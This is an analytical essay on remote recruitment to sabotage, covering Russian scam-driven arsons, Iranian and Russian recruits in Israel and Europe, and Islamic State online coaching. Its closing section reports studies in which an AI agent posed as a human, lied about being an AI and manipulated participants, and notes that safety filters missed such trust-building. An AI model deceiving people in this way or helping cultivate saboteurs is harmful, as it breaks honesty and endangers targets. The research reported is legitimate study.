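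These callers seem to have steadied wavering targets from a distance, at least for the few minutes it takes to light a fire, which Mueller doubted a handler abroad could do. Talking to the target by phone and watching by camera also gives the caller back some of the control that Milgram's experimenter lost when he left the room, because the target can't leave a message unanswered and takes a risk by only pretending to obey.

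Earlier losses probably made people easier to persuade, because the callers promised that they would get their savings back if they set the fire. But a real loss wasn't essential. Tuaita Shamsudinova, a single mother in Tver, had no savings, and the bank rejected her loan application at once. She still set a small fire at an enlistment office to clear debts she didn't have.

Age only partly explains these cases. In an early group of 16, 11 of the people were over 55, according to Meduza's *Arson by proxy*, and a few of the others had a disability or an addiction. Later cases include a sailor, an office clerk, a bulldozer driver and several people of about twenty. Sympathy for Ukraine explains even less, since none of the convicted people had a clear anti-war stance, and character references described some as patriots who supported the president.

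### Whether the defendants were telling the truth

Readers of Russian news sites often suspect that these people took money for the attacks and then made up a story. Defendants facing long sentences do have good reason to claim they were deceived, and in 17 of the 45 cases the court accepted a guilty plea without examining the evidence.

Other people's testimony supports some of the defendants' accounts. Elena Degtereva, a cleaner in Komsomolsk-on-Amur, told her son before the fire that an FSB officer had given her the task. Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her boss before her own fire that she was working with the FSB and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Neither could have made up the story after being caught. Forty of the 45 verdicts mention unidentified people who contacted the defendant, and 27 state that investigators opened a separate case against those people.

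The attackers also behaved as if they believed the callers. Many attacked guarded buildings in daylight, in view of cameras, and made no attempt to run. Kurbanova went home expecting thanks. When plainclothes officers knocked at two in the morning, she opened the door calmly, not realizing they had come to arrest her. During the 2023 wave, the Telegram channel Baza wrote that almost every arsonist had described contact with phone scammers (The Moscow Times, 2023). Baza is pro-Kremlin, so it had no obvious reason to make the arsonists look innocent.

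The slogans people shouted at the scene are poor evidence of what they believed. Ivanova called out "Glory to Ukraine" while on the phone to a supposed FSB agent. Another early arsonist, Yelena Belova, praised Ukraine's Azov unit as police arrested her. The callers had told her that the officers were bandits and that she should give them greetings from Azov. Anti-war Telegram channels at first took her for a fellow opponent of the war.

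### A fire they thought was lawful

Most of these fires count as deliberate sabotage. Kurbanova and Morozova knew that fire damages a building, and the definition doesn't depend on what they thought the damage was for. Russian judges treated the arson as intentional in all 45 verdicts. But in 26 they accepted that someone had deceived the defendant, and in 11 they found both deception and collusion. In a polling-station case, one judge described a woman as unaware of her accomplice's criminal intent but fully aware that her own actions were criminal.

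Sentences varied just as much. Of the 56 outcomes Mediazona could find, 30 were suspended sentences and 13 were prison terms. Everyone convicted of terrorism went to prison, though they had done much the same as the people who avoided it.

A few acts were closer to unwitting. Callers asked some people only to make noise or give a signal, and someone who sets off a firework in a post office may think it will do no harm. A woman named Komaricheva, who had lost 10 million roubles, took a petrol bomb to an address where the thieves were supposedly staying and found that it was an enlistment office. The Moscow Times (2024) said it was unclear whether the callers had told her to set fire to the office. She almost certainly knew the bomb was dangerous, but she may not have known what or whom she was meant to attack.

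Someone asked to burn a building may hold back because it is wrong, or because it is dangerous, frightening and destructive. The callers avoided the moral objection by claiming that the law was on the side of the people they called. They still had to overcome the other objections, and they did so with people who had never done anything of the kind. Kurbanova told the court, "I honestly admit what I did, but I'm not a terrorist!" Her case is good evidence that a lie can make arson acceptable to a law-abiding person, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have talked her into arson she believed to be a crime.

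A smaller group may have known they were dealing with criminals. Meduza describes two women, aged 63 and 68, who had lost money to scammers and then attacked cash machines or an enlistment office because the same scammers demanded it or promised to repay them. Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* reports that Dmitry Baranov, a 21-year-old who had lost three million roubles, threw petrol bombs at an office in Yekaterinburg after a similar promise. If these short accounts are complete, nobody told the three that the attacks were lawful, and they did or attempted serious damage to recover a loss. But several details come from Telegram channels, and the accounts may leave out someone who later posed as an officer.

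### People who tried to stop

Mediazona reports that contact usually ends once the victim has lost their money. This is by far the most common way people got away from the callers, but it is hard to draw conclusions about arson from it, because most of these victims left, or the callers dropped them, before anyone mentioned a fire. They may have been unwilling to burn anything, or may only have realized that the supposed bank official was a thief.

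Some of the people in the verdicts resisted when told to set a fire, then gave in. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, didn't believe a story about soldiers plotting a terrorist attack and refused, but he complied after the supposed FSB officer threatened his family. Olga Gulyaeva, a 48-year-old in the Altai region, tried to refuse when a "police lieutenant" told her to attack a ballot box. According to testimony retold in the verdict, she was crying, and he told her that refusing would make her an accomplice of the criminals. She then complied. Eduard Ovcharenko, the sailor, doubted his instructions but agreed after the callers sent a photograph of an official-looking order.

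Friendliness alone would not have persuaded these three people. Milgram's participants could defy even the experimenter's bluntest command because nothing happened to them if they did, but Vaitzel and Gulyaeva thought that refusing a security officer would harm their families or make them criminals. The callers also kept trying. A 67-year-old woman in Nizhny Tagil told police that a man had been urging her for a month to burn the enlistment office, which suggests that she resisted or stalled for most of that time.

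Some people refused and held to it. An 18-year-old student in Moscow who died in December 2024 had refused to carry out an attack, according to his mother. In November 2026, Москва 24's *В Сочи пенсионерка отказалась устраивать теракт против участника СВО* (2026) reported that a pensioner in Sochi had refused to attack a man who had fought in Ukraine, having realized in time that the task was criminal. If a phone caller was behind the request, her case suggests that such a plan depends on its cover story, and that some people stop once they see through it. These two cases don't show how common refusal is, because people who just hang up are unlikely to make the news.

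Warnings from people close to the target often failed. Degtereva's son stood in her way and told her that the callers were fraudsters, but she pushed past him. Romanovskaya's boss told her she had been deceived, but she insisted that the callers were from the FSB. A son or a boss has little authority compared with a supposed security officer, especially once that officer has told the target to trust nobody. Gulyaeva said nothing to her husband, with whom she did not have a trusting relationship.

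Some targets acted in pairs. Ekaterina Babaeva, a 49-year-old from the Nizhny Novgorod region, went to an enlistment office with her 17-year-old son Maxim, who threw a petrol bomb while she streamed the attack to the callers. Both believed they were part of an FSB operation. She received 13 years and he received four and a half. In Ulan-Ude, the callers brought together two targets, a 34-year-old man and a 70-year-old woman, to carry out an attack. Acting together may have made the operation seem more real to them.

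But the only warnings that appear in verdicts are those that failed. A daughter who prevents a fire by taking her father's phone away leaves no court record, so relatives may succeed far more often than these cases suggest. Strangers at the scene did stop some attacks. In St Petersburg, eyewitnesses held back a 22-year-old student who had already poured fuel on an enlistment office.

### Small fires and long sentences

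The callers were much better at getting people to attempt an attack than at getting them to do damage. Almost all of the 16 attempts in Meduza's 2023 summary failed, and most damaged nothing. Kurbanova dropped her bottle at the door. In September 2025 a court sentenced Alexei Belozersky to 14 years for a fire at an enlistment office. He said people claiming to be FSB officers had ordered it. The fire did 2,700 roubles (about $30) of damage, according to The New Times' *50-year-old Yekaterinburg resident sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2025).

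The December 2024 wave did somewhat more damage. An explosion at a Sberbank branch in St Petersburg damaged cash machines and shattered windows, and a fire destroyed a police car in the same city. In Moscow, police caught an attacker in the act and the fire was soon put out, while another woman went to hospital with second-degree burns, according to Kyiv Post. Fireworks forced the evacuation of a shopping centre and a post office. In the town of Gus Khrustalny, a man drove his car into a recruitment office and set it alight. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian man drives into military recruitment office and sets car alight* (2024) quotes the mayor calling him another victim of Ukrainian scammers, although the mayor gave no evidence. Of the 132 cases whose details Mediazona found, two led to charges of attempted murder.

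The choice of targets helps explain why so little burned. Nearly all were places anyone can walk up to, such as a bank lobby, a parked car or the door of a public office. The callers chose targets that suited the people they had on the line, most of whom had no access to anything more important and didn't know how to start a serious fire. The results come from frightened amateurs attacking the outside of buildings, so we can't infer from them whether an engineer who believed in the same officer would shut down a machine.

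### Authority, fear and affection

Reported cases of people attacking something after a call from a supposed officer outnumber fires connected with online romances by dozens to one. The comparison is uneven because romance scammers want money and seldom ask for a fire. Still, people have repeatedly used authority and fear to bring about sabotage from a distance, and there are almost no recorded cases of anyone doing so through affection.

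Authority also works faster. The call to the Mount Washington restaurant took a single evening. In Russia, Belova set her fire within days of hearing from the callers, and Morozova set hers after about two months. People trusted an office they already respected, so the callers had to pass as officials but didn't have to earn much personal trust. Some personal trust probably did develop, because someone who speaks a hundred times to a caller they believe is rescuing them may well feel grateful or loyal. Testimony about the FSB and duty isn't enough to distinguish that feeling from respect for the office.

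The Russian cases give little support to the idea that a cultivator must lead people to harm by small steps. The strip-search caller did proceed gradually, but Morozova and Kurbanova went from a bank transfer to a petrol bomb in one large step. They did so because the new request seemed to belong to the same police operation they thought they were already helping.

An online partner will find it hard to give a fire that kind of meaning, since nobody expects a girlfriend to have the power to authorize arson. But the partner can pass the person they are deceiving on to a supposed officer who claims that power or can make threats. This is roughly what happened to the boy in Vyborg and the men in Zaporizhzhia.

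## People recruited online for attacks, and where they stopped

Most of the Russian fraud victims thought they were acting lawfully, but many of the people whom Iran, Russia and Islamic State have recruited online knew or suspected that they were working for a hostile power. Their cases show what people will do for money or out of conviction when nobody has told them that the act is lawful. Some of these recruits also did several tasks and then refused one, which is rare in the earlier evidence.

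### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran's campaign to recruit Israelis is the best place to look for escalation, because Israeli indictments often list a recruit's tasks and payments in order. Handlers usually make contact through Telegram or mass text messages, offer money for something trivial and then ask for more. *Spy Versus Spy*, from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, documents at least 31 plots involving Israelis up to 2025. In 25 of them the recruits knew or suspected that they were working for Iran, and 20 involved payment. Recruits lit fires, sprayed slogans and photographed military bases, but none of the plots led to a successful assassination or targeted attack.

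That doesn't mean recruits backed out 31 times, because many of the plots never involved killing anyone, and Israeli authorities say they stopped several murder plots at the last minute, when the recruits might still have gone either way.

The number of people charged has grown since then. The Washington Institute reported 35 in 2025. By February 2026, prosecutors had filed about 40 indictments against some 70 people, according to police figures in The Jerusalem Post. The same newspaper's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment* reported indictments in more than 60 cases by July. These totals are rough. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*, which retells a CNN investigation from May, gives a minimum of 60 people, fewer than the 70 or so in the February police figures.

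In October, mako's *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן* (2026) reported that nearly 100 people had been arrested over two years on suspicion of spying for Iran. It also reported 197 indictments since October 2023, but these include Israelis accused of working for any enemy of Israel. Courts had sentenced only eight of Iran's alleged recruits, so most of the stories below are accusations that no judge has yet ruled on.

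### From slogans to a grenade

In August 2024 someone called "Mari Hossi" contacted Vladislav Viktorson, a 30-year-old from Ramat Gan. According to Ynet's *Israeli couple indicted in Iranian plot to assassinate Israeli officials*, Viktorson and his 18-year-old partner, Anna Bernstein, received $20 for each slogan they spray-painted and earned about $2,000, which implies roughly a hundred slogans. They allegedly got another $1,450 for burning cars in a Tel Aviv park, and $2,850 in advance for more fires.

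The Times of Israel's *Two Israelis arrested for sabotage, plotting assassination for Iran* reports that Hossi then asked Viktorson to kill a prominent Israeli by throwing a grenade into his house. The police and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, say Viktorson agreed and tried to buy weapons. Kershner's New York Times article, based on court documents, describes a plot to kill a professor for $100,000. Viktorson had gone from slogans to planning a murder in about two months when the police arrested the couple in October.

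Ynet reports that he damaged infrastructure, while The Times of Israel says only that Hossi asked him to sabotage cash machines and communications equipment.

Alexander Granovsky went as far as arson and received 13 and a half years, the heaviest sentence so far. *Israeli man arrested for allegedly operating on behalf of Iran* (Ohana and Zitun) describes accusations that he burned eight vehicles. *Israeli Man Indicted for Spying for Iran, Targeting Sensitive Installations* (Benson, 2025) reports that he also filmed power stations. i24NEWS's *Petah Tikva resident suspected of spying for Iran* quotes his explanation: "I need money – they pay and I do it." Granovsky already had a record of drug offences, violence and theft, so his handler may have had little reluctance to overcome.

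These sequences look like the gradual route to sabotage, in which each task makes the next one easier. But they would look much the same if the small tasks only revealed who had been willing all along. Suppose that one person in a hundred would spray a slogan for $20, that one in two thousand would burn a car for pay, and that everyone willing to burn the car would also spray the slogan. Among the people who spray it, the share who would burn a car is then

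(1/2,000) / (1/100) = 1/20,

although none of them has changed. A handler who offers the next task to everyone will end up with a few recruits who seem to have been led to arson step by step.

The speed of the requests suggests that Iran's handlers were mostly looking for people already willing to commit violence. The Washington Institute found that planning for some murders began as soon as nine days after recruitment. Ynet's *How Iran built a spy ring in Israel*, which summarizes Guardian reporting, describes handlers who asked about assassinating senior officials only days after a recruit's first assignments. A handler who expected small tasks to change people gradually would be unlikely to move from posters to murder in a week. Still, the early tasks may have helped persuade recruits, because they showed that the handler really paid and left recruits with a crime to hide from the police.

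### Tasks that recruits turned down

Elimelech Stern, a religious scribe from Beit Shemesh in his early twenties, is the best-known recruit who reportedly refused some tasks. Through most of June 2024 he received tasks over Telegram from a profile called "Anna Elena". The Jerusalem Post reported after his arrest that the tasks included hanging posters, hiding money, and leaving parcels on people's doorsteps with a knife, a threatening message and a doll or severed animal head. He agreed to everything except murder and setting a forest on fire.

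The court that sentenced Stern to three years in February 2026 found that he had been willing to carry out some of the graver tasks and dropped them only because he couldn't manage them, according to The Jerusalem Post. If those tasks included the forest fire, his refusal looks more like a failure, but if they were the threatening parcels, his account and the court's could both be true. Stern also had two other people do some of the work, which may have made it easier for him to agree.

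The oddest refusal came from a recruit who was sent after a nuclear scientist at the Weizmann Institute, an Israeli research centre. According to Ynet's summary, he had searched a park for a buried bag, put up posters and photographed the scientist's home before his handlers offered him $60,000 to kill the scientist and his family and burn down their house. He agreed and hired four local criminals. On September 15, 2024, the group drove to the institute, found a guard at the entrance and drove away. The next day the handlers asked the recruit to return for more photographs. He walked in and photographed the scientist's car, for which they paid him $709, but he refused to plant a tracking device in it.

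The man had hired people to kill a family, so he can hardly have refused the tracker on moral grounds. Perhaps he feared getting caught. He may also have found it easier to arrange a killing than to do something to the car himself, much as nearly all of Milgram's participants continued when someone else pressed the switch. Either way, his refusal is evidence of caution and doesn't show a limit on the harm he would help to cause.

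Other recruits photographed or filmed sensitive sites but did not carry out requests to kill or to find a killer. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) describes a case against seven immigrants from Azerbaijan, including a father and son. This seems to be the family network that, in Ynet's account, photographed ports and air bases but declined to find a hitman. IBTimes UK reports that an army reservist who had filmed military bases did not carry out a request to kill his own commander for $33,000, but it doesn't explain whether he refused, stalled or ran out of time.

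The most detailed accounts of refusal come from a case that reached court on December 6, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes five people in their late teens and early twenties, some of whom had watched buildings for pay. One of them received the first offer through an acquaintance in Ukraine, and it sounded like private detective work, following people suspected of theft or infidelity. A couple in the group allegedly refused to photograph a balloon after learning it was at a military base. Another member at first refused to photograph an airport and told two of the others that the request was plainly Iranian espionage, and one of them replied that they should ask for more money.

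When the handler wanted better footage of a naval base in Eilat, one member of the group asked a woman he knew there to film it. She recognized the place and refused. Unlike the defendants, she had done nothing for the handler before. The difference is consistent with the idea that earlier tasks make later ones harder to refuse, but also with the simpler explanation that the defendants were the kind of people who take such work.

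Prosecutors have no reason to make defendants look more scrupulous than they were, so refusals in an indictment are fairly believable. Most of these recruits turned down one job but kept accepting others. After a refusal, the handler went without a photograph but could ask the same recruit again with a better offer.

A recruit's agreement to carry out an attack is harder to interpret than a refusal. IBTimes UK describes a 19-year-old who falsely told his handler that he served in military intelligence, and an acquaintance who allegedly used AI to forge secret plans for an attack on Iran. If recruits sell invented documents, some will also agree to a murder in the hope of an advance. Viktorson's attempt to buy weapons is therefore much stronger evidence of intent than his promise to use them.

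Iran's handlers apparently noticed that some recruits weren't finishing their missions. The Washington Institute reports an allegation that they told one recruit, Moti Maman, to intimidate Israelis who had failed to complete theirs. Maman, a 72-year-old accused of discussing plots to kill Israel's prime minister and other leaders, had twice travelled to Iran to meet officials. According to Crissy, he told interrogators that he didn't know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars, and that "we are only human."

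### What the jobs paid

The prices below combine the Israeli cases with figures for Russian recruitment from RUSI and ICCT.

| Task | Price | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying graffiti | A few dollars | Russia |
| Spraying one slogan | $20 | Iran |
| Filming vandalism at a mosque | £100 offered | Russia |
| Installing a camera | $400 | Russia |
| Photographing a scientist's car | $709 | Iran |
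| Looking for a buried bag in a park | Nearly $1,000 | Iran |
| Burning cars in a Tel Aviv park | $1,450 | Iran |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 offered | Russia |
| Setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 promised, a used vehicle received | Russia |
| Murder | Up to $10,000 offered | Russia |
| Murder | $33,000 to $100,000 offered | Iran |

Payments rise with the seriousness of the act, but not in proportion to it. Searching for a bag paid more than two thirds of what Viktorson and Bernstein allegedly received for the cars, although it carried far less risk. Overpaying for a first errand may be a cheap way to convince a recruit that the offers of money are real.

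The prices for murder are only offers, and a handler who doesn't expect to pay can offer any amount, so they are a poor measure of what it takes to overcome someone's reluctance to kill. The low prices for other jobs may reflect recruits' need for money more than their willingness. A participant in the RUSI workshop said that Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get.

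### Fires, parcels and a railway line

Russia's campaign in Europe has done more physical damage. By February 2026, ICCT had found 151 incidents since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. *Russia’s low-level agents* describes a Leiden University dataset of 145 agents, mostly men in their mid-thirties, older than the teenagers who often appear in news reports. Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were overrepresented. ICCT found a criminal record for only 44 of the 172 people in its own data. The researchers may have missed some records, but the paid saboteurs do not seem to have been mainly career criminals.

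The case of Roman Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian living in London, is one of the best documented. *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* (Burrows, 2026) retells the evidence from his trial. A Russian-speaking handler using the name "El Money" first paid him to put up anti-Islam posters and graffiti. Lavrynovych said the handler then offered larger sums for fires and threatened him if he refused. Over several days in May 2025, he set fire to a car that had belonged to Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and to two homes linked to Starmer. Starmer's sister-in-law was staying in one of the homes with her family.

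In June 2026 a London jury convicted Lavrynovych and Stanislav Carpiuc of conspiring to damage property by fire and acquitted a third man, according to Associated Press' *London court convicts 2 men of plot to torch houses and car* (2026). It also found Lavrynovych guilty of arson that endangered life. His path from posters to arson resembles Viktorson's, but in this case the fires are not in doubt. The threats are less certain, because a defendant may say he was afraid in the hope of a lighter sentence. Prosecutors presented no evidence that the Russian state was behind the plot, although a former head of the investigation thought it looked like Russian work.

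Lavrynovych did the job badly despite El Money's detailed instructions. The handler wanted publicity, but the video of the burning car lasted only seconds, and another video consisted mostly of the sound of someone striking matches in the dark. Lavrynovych never received the money for the fires.

Most of the targets in Europe were, like these, places that anyone could walk up to. Shops and warehouses burned in Warsaw, Vilnius and London. Attacks on infrastructure were rarer. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and cargo operators had to change their security procedures. The parcel attacks are weak evidence of recruits' willingness to commit sabotage, because the couriers may not have known what they were carrying.

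The explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway in November 2025 was a clearer case of deliberate sabotage. The line carries aid to Ukraine, and according to ICCT one train narrowly missed the broken section. ICCT attributes the attack to three Ukrainians who entered Poland to carry it out and then went to Belarus, while RUSI mentions two who fled there and several others whom police detained. ICCT reports that at least one of the attackers had already worked with Russian intelligence for some time and had taken part in a failed bombing of a factory in Ukraine.

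Training doesn't quite predict whether recruits attacked railways or sprayed paint. The only group that ICCT describes as specially trained was the Serbians who poured paint on Jewish sites in Paris and left pigs' heads outside mosques. Another Serbian reportedly trained them in Serbia. In September 2024, two pairs of recruits tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine, and the second pair could not get it to catch fire. Prior experience seems to have mattered more for the railway attack than for most of the others, but the evidence for this is a single case.

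Political beliefs also mattered in some of the more serious European plots. The people in ICCT's data with a clear pro-Kremlin stance often received several thousand euros, probably because they were willing to take on more ambitious attacks, and some had approached Russian intelligence themselves. Handlers also used beliefs unrelated to Russia. After one hired arsonist failed, they advertised a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house they wanted burned.

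### Islamic State's believers

Islamic State's online coaches had an advantage over Russia's and Iran's recruiters because many of their recruits already wanted to fight. But Dass found that 89 percent of 57 plots the group directed online between 2014 and 2020 failed. The six or so that succeeded were mostly simple attacks with knives or vehicles. Dass attributes the failures to intercepted communications and inexperienced attackers. Few plots seem to have failed because a recruit had second thoughts.

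The seven coached plots that Mueller reviewed, all in the United States in 2015 and 2016, support the same conclusion. None killed anyone except an attacker, and FBI informants or undercover agents had joined five of them. Recruits sometimes disobeyed their coach, but not because they were reluctant to do harm. One man in New England decided to attack police officers instead of the planned target because he couldn't wait, and a teenager in North Carolina declined to make a video before his attack.

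Dass cites a study which found online instruction in at least 16 of 38 European plots linked to Islamic State between January 2014 and October 2016, or 42 percent. Mueller gives a figure of 19, apparently from the same research, and notes that three of those plots involved people who had been foreign fighters, which probably explains the difference. Both figures show that online instruction was common, but neither measures how much it contributed to an attack. Mueller found only one fatal case in which coaching clearly played a large part, the murder of an 85-year-old priest in France by two teenagers. Cells that Islamic State had trained and sent to Europe killed far more people.

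The strongest evidence that remote recruits can be dangerous is the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, in which four men killed more than 130 people. In an interrogation video, one attacker said an online preacher had approached him on Telegram and offered him money. If that is true, the deadliest attack in these three campaigns began with an online message and a promise of pay. But a suspect under Russian interrogation is not a reliable witness. Dass also describes links between the attackers and a wider network in Dagestan, where security forces found weapons and explosives, so people nearby may have given much of the help that a distant handler could not.

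A man who attacked a shrine in Iran in 2023 had also reportedly made contact online. He then spent three months training in Afghanistan. Islamic State could find willing people online, but it appears to have prepared attackers in person for some of its more successful attacks.

### How many people report a recruiter

When the Shin Bet and police announced Viktorson's arrest, they said that "a significant number" of Israelis had either not replied to recruiters or had told the authorities, but Israeli officials have not published a rate. The statement also combines two different reactions, since a recruiter whose message is deleted can still approach others. The SSU's count of more than 5,000 reported approaches in Ukraine doesn't give a rate either.

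In May 2026, thousands of Israelis received text messages offering payment for intelligence work. Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former Shin Bet official, told The New York Times that Iran might be satisfied with one or two recruits out of thousands, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report. This is the closest figure to a success rate, but it is an informed guess about what Iran would accept, and nobody has checked how many people the messages recruited.

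Even an exact count of messages and replies could mislead. Ben-Hanan's wife gets such a text every other day, or about 180 a year. If researchers counted each message as a separate approach, they would record one woman's lack of interest as about 180 refusals.

The growth in cases also does not show whether Israelis have become easier to recruit. The Shin Bet reported that recruitment attempts rose by 400 percent in 2025, according to IBTimes UK. It also launched a campaign called "Easy Money, Heavy Price", warning that a payment of about $1,500 could lead to years in prison. The warnings may have led more people to refuse even as the total number of recruits rose. A survey asking a random sample of people whether a recruiter had contacted them, and what they did next, would help settle this.

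### Whether haste explains the failures

Someone who believes in slow cultivation could object that none of Iran's or Russia's recruiters really tried it. A handler who proposes a murder nine days after first contact has had no time to win trust, and one who doesn't pay a recruit for setting a fire loses any trust he had. Stern's contact with "Anna Elena" was intensive but lasted less than a month. So the recruits who refused jobs involving a tracker or a search for a hitman were refusing someone who paid them, and they might have agreed if a close friend had asked.

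The objection is sound when applied to refusals. These campaigns are better evidence of what recruiters can achieve with little effort than of what they could achieve with a lot. Even with little effort, they got people to burn cars, shops and warehouses, and to set fires at two homes linked to a prime minister.

A few longer relationships give some idea of what patience adds. The Washington Institute describes a cell of people of Azeri descent, probably the same group as the family network, that had spied for Iran for about two years before the authorities caught it. By then its members were watching a senior military figure whom Iran had told them to kill. If this was the network that declined to find a hitman, its members were willing after two years of paid work to help prepare a killing but not to arrange one. An Islamic State coach and his colleagues spent at least 17 months working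 with a small group in India. Those recruits seem to have been willing, but the pistols they received were rusty and their attempt to make explosives failed.

In Europe, people with older ties were sometimes involved in more serious plots. Besides the railway bomber, ICCT describes Dieter S., who planned attacks on NATO bases and German railways with two others. He had fought for a pro-Russian militia in Ukraine a decade earlier and stayed in touch with his former commander. His case fits the idea that a long relationship makes serious sabotage more likely, but this relationship came from fighting in a war, and intelligence services presumably give their most serious jobs to people they already trust. Neither case shows what would happen if someone built the relationship entirely through messages.

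Israel's operations provide the best support for patient recruitment. The Washington Institute contrasts Iran's "shotgun recruitment" with Israel's slow vetting and training of agents. Iranians working for Israel helped smuggle in vehicles that were later used against Iranian air defences during the 12-day war in 2025. They helped a foreign service attack critical equipment, which is close to the bottom of the table of requests. However, Israel also sent its own operatives into Iran, and the Washington Institute doesn't suggest that it recruited or trained the Iranians only at a distance. Their success is strong evidence that careful selection and training work, but much weaker evidence that remote affection does.

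More affection would not have prevented several of the failures either. The men who drove to the Weizmann Institute would still have met the same guard, and the Indian group would still have had rusty pistols. Patience would help most if the handler used the time to teach a recruit or to find someone who already worked inside the guarded site.

Iran did reach a few such people. One of the five defendants charged in December 2026 was a soldier who repaired armoured vehicles, and he allegedly sent videos from his own base. Raz Cohen, a reservist in Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system, allegedly passed on details of how it worked and received about $1,000 for the location of one battery. Both could have done more than take photographs. But the reported charges against them are about contact with Iran and passing on information, and include no request to damage anything, so we can't tell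 whether either man would have refused.

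## What changes when the persuader is an AI

Cultivating a target slowly takes up a recruiter's time, which may be one reason Iran's and Russia's recruiters rushed. An AI system could write to a target every day for a year without taking up a recruiter's time. That would matter for sabotage only if people come to trust an AI much as they trust a person, and if this trust makes them willing to do harm. There is some experimental evidence on trust, but the evidence on harm is more limited. Much of it comes from laboratory studies of minor wrongs and from the cases of two men who armed themselves and set out after becoming attached to a chatbot.

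### A week of chatting with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer agreed to chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was in fact an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Thirty-two people started the study and 22 finished.

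Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. They asked about the participant's life, offered emotional support and gradually revealed details of their invented lives. The researchers kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic.

The agent needed extra software to pass as human. The software cut long replies into short bursts, added typing errors, delayed answers by a few minutes and kept the agent offline at night. After a long silence, the agent sent a light message to restart the conversation, unless the participant seemed to have signed off. It still made mistakes, such as forgetting someone's name or introducing itself twice, but participants accepted simple excuses. One participant asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

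At the end of the week, participants filled in standard questionnaires about trust and closeness. The AI scored higher overall (*p* = 0.007). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about seven experiments in a thousand. The AI did best on emotional trust (*p* = 0.004). Its lead on reliability was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.076). This distinction matters for sabotage because someone about to risk prison needs to believe the other person will keep their promises, as well as enjoy their company.

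On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a phone app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of participants (about 10 people) and the human with 18 percent (about 4).

Everyone had both partners, so the useful comparison is between people who installed only the AI's app and people who installed only the human's. Suppose that the four who did as the human asked also did as the AI asked. Then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. If each of those six had been equally likely to favour either partner, the chance of all six favouring the same one would be

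2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

If instead the two groups did not overlap, the split is ten to four, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 0.18. The paper calls the difference in compliance significant, but by this test it is significant only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

Even if the gap is real, the AI's charm may not explain all of it. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The two partners also differed in how much attention they gave. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive".

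The human partners were people from the first author's university, who chatted as part of their regular work after six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, fear their captors, so the human score probably understates what a syndicate can do. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) omits this caveat and cites the same percentages as direct evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators, although the study compared AI only with these beginners.

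Participants also received a modest payment and instructions to keep chatting, whereas a scammer's target can stop replying on the first day. The ten people who dropped out cited a lack of time or interest, so those who stayed may have been unusually fond of online conversation. On the other hand, newer models have long since replaced both models in the experiment, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

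### From an app to a crime

After a week of conversation with the AI, about twelve of the 22 participants did not install an app when it asked, although installing one takes a minute, hurts nobody and is easy to undo. Gressel and colleagues chose this request because stealing participants' savings would have been unethical, and they say their compliance rates don't predict financial losses. The rates are even less useful for predicting arson, because someone can trust a friend completely and still refuse to hurt a stranger.

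Scam syndicates seem to doubt that AI can handle the difficult part of a scam. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI between late 2024 and 2025 said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But they left the extraction stage to people, because it requires improvisation and a close reading of the target's mood. Insiders also said that trafficked workers cost less than model use, though prices may have changed since.

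Safety filters are unlikely to detect the early stages of cultivation. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the tools correctly identified any of them, although Meta's flagged nearly 98 percent of conversations from a tax scam. Trust-building looks harmless because it consists of friendly messages until the request arrives. A request to set a fire would be much easier to spot, so a commercial model might help a cultivator build the friendship but then refuse to help with the request. A cultivator would avoid that refusal by running its own model.

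### Bad bargains, cheating and electric shocks

Other experiments have tested more harmful requests than the one involving an app, though none comes close to sabotage. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while a persuader pushed them towards right or wrong answers. An AI was more persuasive than humans who earned a bonus for succeeding, including when it pushed people towards wrong answers that cost them money. These humans had a better reason to try than the partners in the WhatsApp study, so the result is stronger evidence that AI can outdo ordinary people at persuasion. It provides little evidence about what happens when people know the answer they are being pushed towards is wrong.

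Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a scam in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI. In some groups, the AI had a hidden aim of steering them towards a worse option. In the financial decisions, about 62 percent of participants moved towards the harmful option when the AI had that aim, compared with 36 percent when it was neutral. Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference. The harm in these scenarios fell on the participants themselves, as in most romance scams.

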